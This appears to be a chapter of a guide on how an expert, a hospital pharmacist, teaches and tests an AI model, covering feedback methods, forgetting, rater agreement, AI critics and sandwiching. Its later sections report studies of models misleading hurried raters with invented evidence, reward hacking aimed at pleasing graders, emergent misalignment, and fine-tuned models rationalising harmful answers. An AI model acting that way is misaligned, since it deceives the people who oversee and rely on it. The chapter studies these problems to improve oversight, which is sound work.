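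She can also learn from a mixed pattern. If the assistant stops the simvastatin for itraconazole only when the question mentions muscle pain, it may have connected her warning with the symptom rather than the drug. She can add that as a fifth rule and write a question to test it.

The engineer also has to check for changes in answers she didn't mean to affect. She can put 60 unrelated questions to the old and new versions, some about other drugs or other hospital business and a few with no connection to medicine, because narrow training sometimes causes bad behaviour on distant subjects. She compares the answers without knowing which version wrote which. If the training had made 5% of such answers worse, the chance of seeing no worse answer among 60 would be about 4.6% (0.95^60). Finding none therefore makes widespread damage unlikely, but it can't rule out a fault that affects one answer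 in a hundred.

Reading 60 pairs closely could take 15 hours at the times assumed earlier. A language model can shorten this by picking out the pairs in which the advice differs and setting aside those where only the wording differs. The pharmacist should still read ten of the pairs it set aside, in case it missed a difference in the advice. To learn how much the answers vary by chance, the engineer can run the old version twice and count the differences between the two sets of answers.

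How she fixes a failure depends on where the lesson is stored. If it is in a note, she can reword the note and rerun the test within minutes. If it is in a rubric, she scores the bad answer by hand to find the criterion that gave it credit. If the corrected searches all involve clarithromycin, she adds some in which the antibiotic is harmless. If the lesson is in the weights, she writes pairs of examples that distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, and the engineer retrains the model from the earlier version. She then needs new test questions, because the model could now answer the old ones from memory.

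## Limiting how much the teaching changes the model

Retraining the assistant on the simvastatin lesson can also change its answers to unrelated questions. This part of intrusiveness may be called spillover. The other part may be called replacement, because the teacher's work replaces the model's own during a task.

| Teaching | Replacement during the task | Spillover to other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
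| Rating a draft | None | None until training uses the rating, then possibly wide |
| Criticising a draft | None, unless the model rewrites the draft | Small in the context, possibly wide in the weights |
| Correcting a search step | One step | Small in the context; in the weights, probably greatest for other searches |
| Writing the answer | The whole answer | Small in the context, possibly wide in the weights |

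Ratings replace less of the model's work than any other method in the table, but their effects can spread just as widely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't change the GPT-4o answers they were rating, but training on those ratings probably helped make the model flatter people on all kinds of subjects. By contrast, an example answer in the context replaces a whole draft but has no effect on the model once the pharmacist deletes it.

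### Why perfect examples leave a model unprepared

Replacement takes up the expert's time and also limits what the assistant learns. Suppose the pharmacist records fifty complete searches, opening the right reference every time, and an engineer trains the assistant to copy them. If the assistant later opens a patient leaflet by mistake, its next step is more likely to be wrong too, because none of her recordings show how to recover from that mistake.

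*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much errors can compound when a model imitates an expert. If the model errs with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into, it can make up to T²ε extra mistakes over T steps. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that is up to 20² × 0.01 = 4 mistakes per run, compared with an expected 0.2 if one error didn't lead to another.

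Their remedy, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), has the expert correct the learner in situations the learner has reached itself:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner does the task. The expert notes what she would have done at each point it reached.
3. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps the version that does best on a validation test.

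With this method, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as long as an expert who took over after an error could soon get back on course.

The researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and a track that floats in space. A learner that only copied the expert's laps kept falling off, however many laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly identical and never included a recovery. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of jumping from there.

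These learners were simple controllers, not language models, but the same problem can arise with any assistant that works in steps. The pharmacist could let a test copy of the assistant work through old questions, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone, and note what she would have done at each step. At ten minutes a step, a 20-step run would take her more than three hours. Correcting only the first mistake and continuing from there takes less time. This happened in FITS, where the crowdworker's query or reply replaced the bot's. But the bot then never has to deal with the consequences of its own error. She could instead write down a correction for the first mistake, let the run continue without applying it, and correct one later step that the mistake made harder.

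### Critiques compared with corrected actions

DAgger gives the learner the action to take but doesn't explain what was wrong with the one it took. Zeng and colleagues tested whether adding an explanation helps. Their teacher was a language model, and the students practised on simulated customer service and online shopping.

Each student attempted every training task 16 times without interruption, and the teacher then judged every step. For each wrong step, the teacher wrote a critique and the correct action. The researchers left the wrong step in the student's context, added a fixed message marking it as a mistake, and trained the student to write the critique and then the correct action. They also trained the student on its own correct steps, at a tenth of the weight. During testing, they didn't give the students critiques or ask them to criticise themselves.

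The table gives the average success rate over four students and two kinds of task:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake removed from the context | 51.2% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake left in the context | 52.5% |
| Critique only | 57.4% |
| Critique and corrected action | 59.5% |

Students that learned only to explain their mistakes did better in all eight cases than students that learned only the corrections. Students that learned both also beat corrections alone in all eight, though the advantage varied widely. One student gained 27 percentage points in the online store, and without that result the average advantage falls from about 8 points to under 6.

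In customer service, copying the teacher's complete runs worked slightly better than critiques for two of the three smaller students. In the online store, it left all three worse than before any training, with success rates of 15% to 19%. They kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. They seem to have learned how the teacher looked for products but not when it stopped. For the two students that did well from copying in customer service, an even mix of complete runs and critiques worked better than either alone.

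The teacher's knowledge of each task mattered more than its instructions on how to criticise. In customer service, giving the teacher minimal instructions lowered the smaller students' scores by only about 2.7 points, compared with 7.5 when it couldn't see the reference actions and evaluation criteria. A second round of critiques helped every student in the online store, but in customer service it made two of the four worse.

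If this carries over to people, the pharmacist needs the patient's record and the hospital's policy in front of her when she writes feedback, but she doesn't need a course in how to write it. The evidence for this is indirect, because the teacher in the study could look up the right answer, while the pharmacist often has to work it out first.

### A penalty on distance from the starting model

Critiques and corrections made on the model's own attempts reduce replacement. Spillover calls for a limit on how far training can move the model, and developers who use reinforcement learning usually set one with a penalty. Training then maximises

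average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new model writes, the software takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and then averages over the answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how much each unit of distance costs. The best trade-off has a simple form:

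new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the assistant gives the dangerous advice to watch for muscle pain with probability 0.9 and the safe advice to stop the simvastatin with probability 0.1. The pharmacist's rating gives the dangerous answer a reward of 0 and the safe answer a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The dangerous answer then has a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and the safe answer has a weight of 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives the safe answer a probability of about 0.45.

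Training stops there because going further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. If the assistant always gave the safe answer, the reward would be 1, but the distance would be log 10, or 2.30, and the penalty 1.15. The total would be −0.15, which is worse than the 0.10 the assistant scores with no training. At the best point, the total is about 0.25.

| β | Probability of the safe answer |
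|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | More than 0.999 |

A hospital can't accept an assistant that is dangerous 55% of the time, so β has to be small for this lesson. The penalty limits corrections as well as side effects. A team can lower β or give potentially lethal errors a larger reward gap, which has the same effect on those questions but keeps the others under tighter control.

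The formula also shows why ratings can't teach an answer the model almost never gives. If the safe advice started with a probability of 1 in 10,000, training with a β of 0.5 would raise it to only about 7 in 10,000. As the DITTO experiment suggested, the pharmacist would first need to write a few demonstrations.

### Forgetting under imitation and reinforcement learning

When a model loses old abilities while learning a new task, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less of it than fine-tuning on supplied answers, even though ratings give the model so much freedom. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions, some by fine-tuning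 and some by reinforcement learning with a plain right-or-wrong reward and no distance penalty.

Among versions of the model that reached the same skill on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost intact, while the fine-tuned ones lost much more. The loss was greatest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

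The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the new and old models, measured only on questions from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language model experiments and 96% in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well.

In the digit experiment, a network had to tell even numbers from odd ones and could answer an even number with any even digit. Fine-tuning trained it to give one arbitrary choice of correct digits, while reinforcement learning let it keep the correct digits it was already likely to give. The researchers then calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs and fine-tuned it on those, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The damage therefore comes from training a model on answers far from those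 it would already give, not from imitation itself.

Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model trains on its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether learning from wrong answers also helped. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as one that also used its wrong answers. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

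Several later studies agree that practising on its own answers protects a model:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that having the model write new training answers at the start of each pass can be enough to reduce forgetting. Writing them all once, before training, led to severe forgetting.
- *GFT* (2026) measured the largest distance and the most forgetting after fine-tuning, this time with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.
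- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forgetting after fine-tuning depends on the match between teacher and student. Answers from Qwen3-32B did much broader damage to a Gemma model than to another Qwen model.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) complicate the explanation in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their model also kept more of its old abilities after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone, but it ended up further from the starting model in KL divergence. After reinforcement learning, it still used about 68% of the components the original model used for the task, compared with 52% after fine-tuning. This doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, because the researchers measured the distance on old tasks instead of the new one and applied reinforcement learning to a model they had already fine-tuned. It does suggest that a small distance doesn't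 prove a model is undamaged.

All these experiments used small or medium-sized models, and most scored answers on correctness, so they don't show that training on ratings leaves the rest of a model's behavior unchanged. Reinforcement learning can leave a model's knowledge of chemistry intact and still make its answers longer or more flattering on every subject, if such answers score higher.

### Does imitation only memorise?

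A model can also fail by learning a lesson too literally. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.) During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, the instructions changed these values to 11, 12 and 13. The model also learned to follow directions through a city using compass points, then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

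| Success under the changed rule | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation steps, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Although the prompt included the new rule each time, the fine-tuned model had learned the old one so firmly that it could hardly use the new one. Similarly, if a hospital changed its list of preferred antibiotics, an assistant could keep recommending from the old list even with the new one in its context. Chu and colleagues still found fine-tuning useful as a first stage because it taught the model the answer format that reinforcement learning then relied on.

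The title became a slogan, but later work has narrowed its claim. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved little outside mathematics, and some of its other scores had dropped. After eight passes, it had recovered and improved further, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing. The quality of the training answers also mattered. When they were short solutions written by people, often with steps missing, the larger model's programming score fell to 20.4%.

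Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning more data than fine-tuning. In their set-up, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning used one correct answer. When they gave fine-tuning the same number of attempts (about 138,000, including wrong ones), it did as well as reinforcement learning on general reasoning. It did better still when 90% of the attempts came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model.

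Fine-tuning can generalise if the model is capable and is trained on enough varied answers in a style close to its own. A pharmacist with 30 demonstrations can't meet those conditions by herself, so she has to assume that they may teach a fixed habit, and test for it by changing a rule and checking whether the model follows the new one.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a kind of spillover in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models on code with security flaws. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced the effect with risky financial data. Before this training, Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers on the test, meaning answers that conflict with what people want from an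 assistant. Afterwards, 40.7% of its answers were misaligned, and it also scored lower on a separate test of honesty. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but between 21% and 24% of its answers were still misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the same training can ruin a model's answers to some questions and leave others unaffected. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. The original model's internal response to a question helped predict how badly the trained model would answer it, so part of the pattern existed before the training.

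The risk for the pharmacist is teaching bad medicine by accident, for example if someone carelessly enlarges the training set with old answers that contain outdated doses. These findings suggest that the harm might spread beyond dosing.

Training on correct solutions can also make a model less safe. Ren and colleagues used only verified mathematics solutions, but all three models they tested became much more willing to answer harmful requests. Typically, a model began with a warning, justified answering in its reasoning with a phrase such as "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. Such self-justification appeared in 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's replies, up from 6.3% before training. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning raised the share to 31.0% and weakened refusals much less. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to keep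 working at a problem until it found a solution, and treated its own refusal as another obstacle. They started from models without safety training, so an assistant that has had such training may respond differently.

### Choosing how to store the lesson

A team can limit spillover most simply by using the mildest method that passes its tests.

| Method | Main cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
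| Note in the context | Space in the context on every question; the model may not follow it | Delete the note |
| Corrections that software retrieves when relevant | Upkeep, and errors in choosing which ones apply | Delete the correction |
| Small adapter | Training and a full round of tests | Switch it off |
| Full fine-tuning | More computing, a complete new copy of the model and a full round of tests | Return to the earlier version |

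Retrieval helps when there are too many readable notes to include them all with every question. Four hundred notes of 50 tokens each would add 20,000 tokens to each question.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an engineer trains while the original weights stay fixed. In a common design, the engineer trains two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 weights, and the software adds their product to an original table of 4,096 by 4,096. The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original. The hospital can keep separate adapters for separate departments and remove one in seconds. But a small adapter doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. *RL's Razor* found that the size of the change in the weights poorly predicted how much the model forgot, so an adapter needs the same tests as full fine-tuning.

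The choice of training answers also affects spillover, whichever weights the engineer trains. The easiest precaution is to mix in old questions with good answers. In the simplified mathematical model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on new material alone completely eliminates the old behaviour, while replaying old examples prevents this. The original model can write most of the answers to the old questions, so they take little of the pharmacist's time.

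She can also let the assistant write several drafts and use the ones she accepts as demonstrations. Because she doesn't change the wording, the training answers stay close to what the assistant already tends to write. But to get the protection found in *Retaining by Doing*, the engineer has to collect new drafts as the model changes, and someone has to check each batch.

If the drafts are never good enough, the model can learn less directly from the expert's own answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a model, much as Zhu and colleagues did. One copy sees the expert's answer, and the other is trained without it, on text it writes itself. In a test on software tools, the copy with the demonstration solved every task, compared with 42% without. Its distance from the original model was 0.68, whereas ordinary fine-tuning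 on the demonstrations moved the model by 1.26. The method taught a model three skills in a row without losing the earlier ones. It needs more computing, because the model has to write answers throughout training, and it works only with a model that can already make good use of an example. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that self-distillation also carries over some of the model's original errors, which ordinary fine-tuning can remove.

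### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a new version still does what the old one did. The engineer should run the old version first and save its results, then run these tests after any change to the weights:

- Ask 300 questions from the hospital's work that the old version answered correctly. If the new version fails none, the true share of damaged answers is probably below 1%.
- Run public tests of general ability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used six, including IFEval for following instructions, MMLU for general knowledge, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions and HumanEval for programming.
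- Send harmful requests that the assistant should refuse. Ren and colleagues used a set called HEx-PHI.
- Put a rule in the context that contradicts the training answers, such as a new list of antibiotics, and check that the assistant follows it.
- Start the assistant halfway through a search that has already gone wrong, and see whether it recovers.
- Repeat the comparison of old and new answers to unrelated questions from the simvastatin test, including some open questions.

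A program can mark most of these, so the pharmacist only needs to check the failures and a sample of the open answers. The engineer should also track the distance between the old and new models on the training questions. The old model answers the questions, and the software divides each answer's probability under the old model by its probability under the new one, takes the logarithm, and averages the results. This needs no expert or old test data. If two versions have learned the lesson equally well, the one closer to the old model is the safer choice.

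Testing versions from several points in training is worthwhile. Ren and colleagues saw other abilities dip and then recover with more passes through the data, while Gekhman and colleagues saw hallucinations increase with longer training on unfamiliar facts. The pharmacist's lessons may contain both reasoning and new facts, so we can't predict which version will be best.

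## When the expert cannot explain or judge the answer

All these tests rely on the pharmacist to state the rule she meant to teach and to recognise a good answer. Sometimes she can't. She may know the right advice but not how she reached it, a colleague may disagree with her, or the assistant's work may be too long or too good for her to judge.

### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but struggle to put into words. The usual way to capture it is to interview experts about their decisions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do better by reading records of experts at work.

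The study used 700 conversations between mathematics tutors and young children, each ending in a child's mistake. In one, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child says ten are left. The novice tutor called this a good try and moved on. An expert, asked later for a better reply, suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned what they said into a three-step procedure: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy.

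Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations, with both the novice's and the expert's replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process as a guide. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and another that had to have three steps. GPT-4o then used each guide to respond to 122 mistakes, and about 90 online participants with no experience of tutoring mathematics used it to respond to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful and caring they were, and also scored its own replies on how human they sounded.

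| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' shortfall from experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, in any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form guide from conversations beat the interview guide in both tests, and novices who used it scored about as well as the experts. But most of its advantage was in tone, and the two guides didn't differ significantly in usefulness in either test. The guide from conversations told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, while the interview guide listed encouragement as one option among many. General tutoring tips from two university websites produced replies with similar overall scores, but the guide from conversations made the replies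 more useful.

The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Eight experienced tutors checked 40 of the scores, and their rankings matched GPT-4o's fairly well overall (correlation 0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether children learned more. The interview guide consisted mainly of lists of options, so a guide with clearer instructions might have done better. The main findings also held with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but guides written by the older Claude 3 Haiku did not improve its replies.

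The pharmacist can still use the method. She collects 60 of her past replies to doctors, with the patient information she had at the time. A strong model drafts rules from 40 of them. She deletes any rules she disagrees with, and an engineer checks whether the remaining rules predict her advice in the other 20 cases. In the DRACULA study of research agents, rules that a model inferred from people's choices predicted those choices slightly better than rules people wrote themselves.

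The model may mistake a correlation for the expert's reason. If she often lowers doses for patients over 80 because many of them have weak kidneys, the model may propose a rule about age. She can test that rule on the case of an 85-year-old with healthy kidneys. If she based her advice on an unrecorded phone call, the model can't recover the real reason and may produce a plausible substitute.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

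Before two pharmacists teach the same assistant, an engineer should find out how often they agree. Suppose they judge 100 drafts separately:

| | Second pharmacist: good | Second pharmacist: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist: good | 45 | 15 |
| First pharmacist: bad | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 70 drafts, but would often agree by luck. Each calls 60% of the drafts good, so if their judgements were unrelated, they would still agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

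kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38

With only 100 drafts, the margin of error is about 0.19 either way, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.56.

High agreement can also hide frequent disagreement about a rare verdict. Suppose each pharmacist calls ten of the 100 drafts dangerous, but only five drafts are on both lists. They agree on 90 drafts, yet kappa is only 0.44, and they disagree on ten of the 15 drafts that at least one of them called dangerous. The hospital should count those 15 drafts separately.

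Agreement among experts in professional fields varies widely. It was moderate when experts marked PRBench answers against rubrics, but only slightly better than chance when MATRI's medical professionals scored communication. Low agreement may mean that the experts are careless, that the instructions are vague, or that the profession has no settled answer, and each cause needs a different response.

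### Averaging, discussing or keeping disagreement

Averaging works best when experts look for the same thing but their ratings vary somewhat at random. The tutors in the study by Cho and colleagues show how much it can help. Six of them rated each reply, and the reliability of their average score was 0.81 for one set of replies and 0.77 for the other. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

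k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Based on the tutors' results, the estimated reliability is about 0.4 for one tutor's ratings and would be about 0.67 for three tutors' ratings combined. A hospital scoring the clarity of its assistant's answers would therefore gain a lot from a second and third rater.

Averaging experts' ratings is dangerous when one expert has noticed something the others missed. If two pharmacists give a draft nine out of ten and a third gives it one because she spotted the simvastatin, the average is above six. For safety, one well-founded objection should be enough to hold back the draft until they have discussed it. They should write down their verdicts before they talk, so that the most senior person doesn't settle the outcome by speaking first. Then they should compare the facts they each used. If they used different facts, the assistant probably needs to ask for the missing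 one. If they interpreted a criterion differently, they should rewrite it.

Discussion can also show that the reference answer is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes raters who seemed to rely too much on a model's verdict that another AI system had behaved suspiciously. When the researchers read the record, they found the data theft the model had described. The reference label apparently recorded only whether the theft had succeeded.

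Sometimes both experts would defend their answers after a full discussion. The assistant can then give both options and say when each applies, or use a separate note for each department. Disagreement can also be kept in the training data. Suppose seven of ten pharmacists prefer draft A to draft B. An engineer can train the reward model with the loss

−0.7 × log P − 0.3 × log(1 − P)

where P is the model's predicted chance that a pharmacist prefers A. The loss is smallest when P is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the drafts' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the engineer recorded only the majority's choice, training would keep widening the gap as if all ten had agreed.

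### Wrong answers that win approval

Several experts can also agree on a wrong answer, especially if they have little time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes this more likely.

One model answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and another with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded a second model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because the raters also tended to rely on a few simple tests.

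Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers about the stories, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The table shows how often the raters were wrong overall, and how often they accepted an incorrect output on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

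| Task and reward | All errors, before and after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, although the models had hardly become more accurate. The story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. The programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier.

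Later work casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories to 482 tokens during training. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

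Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but perhaps not all, of the difference. They didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, and they doubted that similar faults explained most of the programming result.

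Wen and colleagues defend their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. Their raters' errors are still good evidence that people in a hurry can be fooled, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training on ratings makes models misleading. However, the withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that users' clicks can push a model towards pleasing answers.

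Standard tests may also miss such problems. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) summarises another team's experiment with a frontier-scale model, in which a monitor flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of training episodes. In standard audits, the team still rated the model's overall alignment as high as before the training.

The pharmacist should make sure that she and the reward model both have the evidence an answer depends on. She should also time how long she takes to check a medicine review properly. If she needs 20 minutes, ratings she gives after three minutes mostly reflect how convincing the review sounds.

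### AI critics

When an output is too long to check, another model, called an AI critic, can look for faults in it. For example, if the assistant reports no interactions among a patient's twelve drugs, the critic can point to one pair and quote a passage that contradicts the report. The pharmacist can check that objection in a minute.

The critic saves the pharmacist time, but a review it doesn't object to may still contain a dangerous error. Suppose ten of 100 reviews contain one, and the critic finds eight of them but wrongly objects to 18 of the other 90. The pharmacist then has 26 objections to check. Two dangerous reviews remain among the 74 without an objection, so she would have to read about 37 of those for each error she found.

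A critic's help can also lead people to the wrong answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which three people chose the right option without help. Three others, who saw the question broken into smaller questions with the model's answer to each, all chose the wrong option and took longer. The researchers picked this example because the effect was unusually large, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

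People may still misjudge an answer after checking it themselves. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched GPT-4's answers online, some with the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage.

Which cases people get help with also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI fact-checker as an assistant to human raters on claims where an AI was less confident. The AI was less accurate on these claims than unaided raters. An assistant's verdict may therefore be least reliable on the questions a hospital is most likely to pass to its pharmacist. She should write down her own verdict before reading the critic's quotations, and see the critic's verdict last, if at all.

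The hospital should test the critic before relying on it. Wen and colleagues noted that most research on AI help for raters hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. An engineer could take 40 correct reviews and plant a convincing error in half of them, such as a quotation that leaves out an exception. The pharmacist would get the critic's help with half of the flawed reviews and half of the correct ones. The team could then compare how many errors she finds, how many correct reviews she rejects and how long she takes, with and without the critic. The critic should also be a different model from the assistant, since two copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors.

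### Sandwiching

Planted errors only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a broader test called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then judge how well they succeeded. The non-experts stand in for future experts supervising a model that knows more than they do, but in this test today's experts can still find their mistakes.

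In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes while they answered exam questions from many subjects and, under a five-minute limit, questions about long stories. The researchers marked the answers with existing answer keys instead of asking experts.

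| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants learned to ask about separate facts before asking the whole question, and to repeat questions in a new chat to see whether the model contradicted itself. But they sometimes accepted false claims that the model made confidently. When their weighted vote on an exam answer was most certain, it was right only 81% of the time. The table covers only four people for each task, because the researchers excluded one participant from each group who had done unusually well without help. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which the full design doesn't allow.

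Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants did worse when they talked to the model for longer. Much of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

In a new experiment, 192 online participants answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few of them knew these subjects, and the model, GPT-3.5, was right 75% of the time. Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Those who first read arguments for both possible answers got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but the overall benefit was not significant.

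Newer research applies sandwiching to work that has no answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies people who want software but can't fully specify it or check the result. According to the paper, reviewing finished code takes considerable expertise, and reviewers can confuse programming faults with misunderstood requirements. A hospital could similarly check whether a doctor and the assistant agree on what a medicine review should cover before anyone judges the review.

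The pharmacist could run a small version of sandwiching. Junior doctors would judge 60 of the assistant's drafts, half with an AI critic's help and half without, and she would then judge all 60. The engineer should also work out how often the doctors' judgements would have matched hers if they had accepted every draft. If their judgements with the critic's help match hers no more often than that, the hospital shouldn't let them replace hers.

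### Teaching a model that matches or beats the expert

Once the assistant is as good as the pharmacist, her written answers become much less useful as demonstrations. Training on them makes the assistant more like her, even where it was already better. She should then write answers only for questions where her hospital sets the standard, such as when to phone a warning to the ward.

Guided search is likely to stay useful longest of the three methods, because the expert can supply facts that a model can't work out from general ability. A model that is better at pharmacology than she is would still need to be told that the hospital changed its preferred antibiotic yesterday or that a patient's record is out of date. She can also check a quoted passage even if the model is better at pharmacology. Since her advantage comes from what she knows rather than her search technique, she should stop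 correcting the model's queries once they work as well as hers.

Ratings remain useful as long as judging an answer is easier than producing one. An expert who couldn't write the best possible review of twelve drugs may still recognise a dangerous dose in a review. But when she can no longer tell a better review from a more persuasive one, training on her ratings rewards persuasion. Ye and Benton's success with a weak grader doesn't solve this, because the expert who taught that grader was always stronger than the model in training. Ratings of goals are different, because a model's superior knowledge can't settle questions that are partly about values, such as whether patients should accept more side effects for a better chance of recovery.

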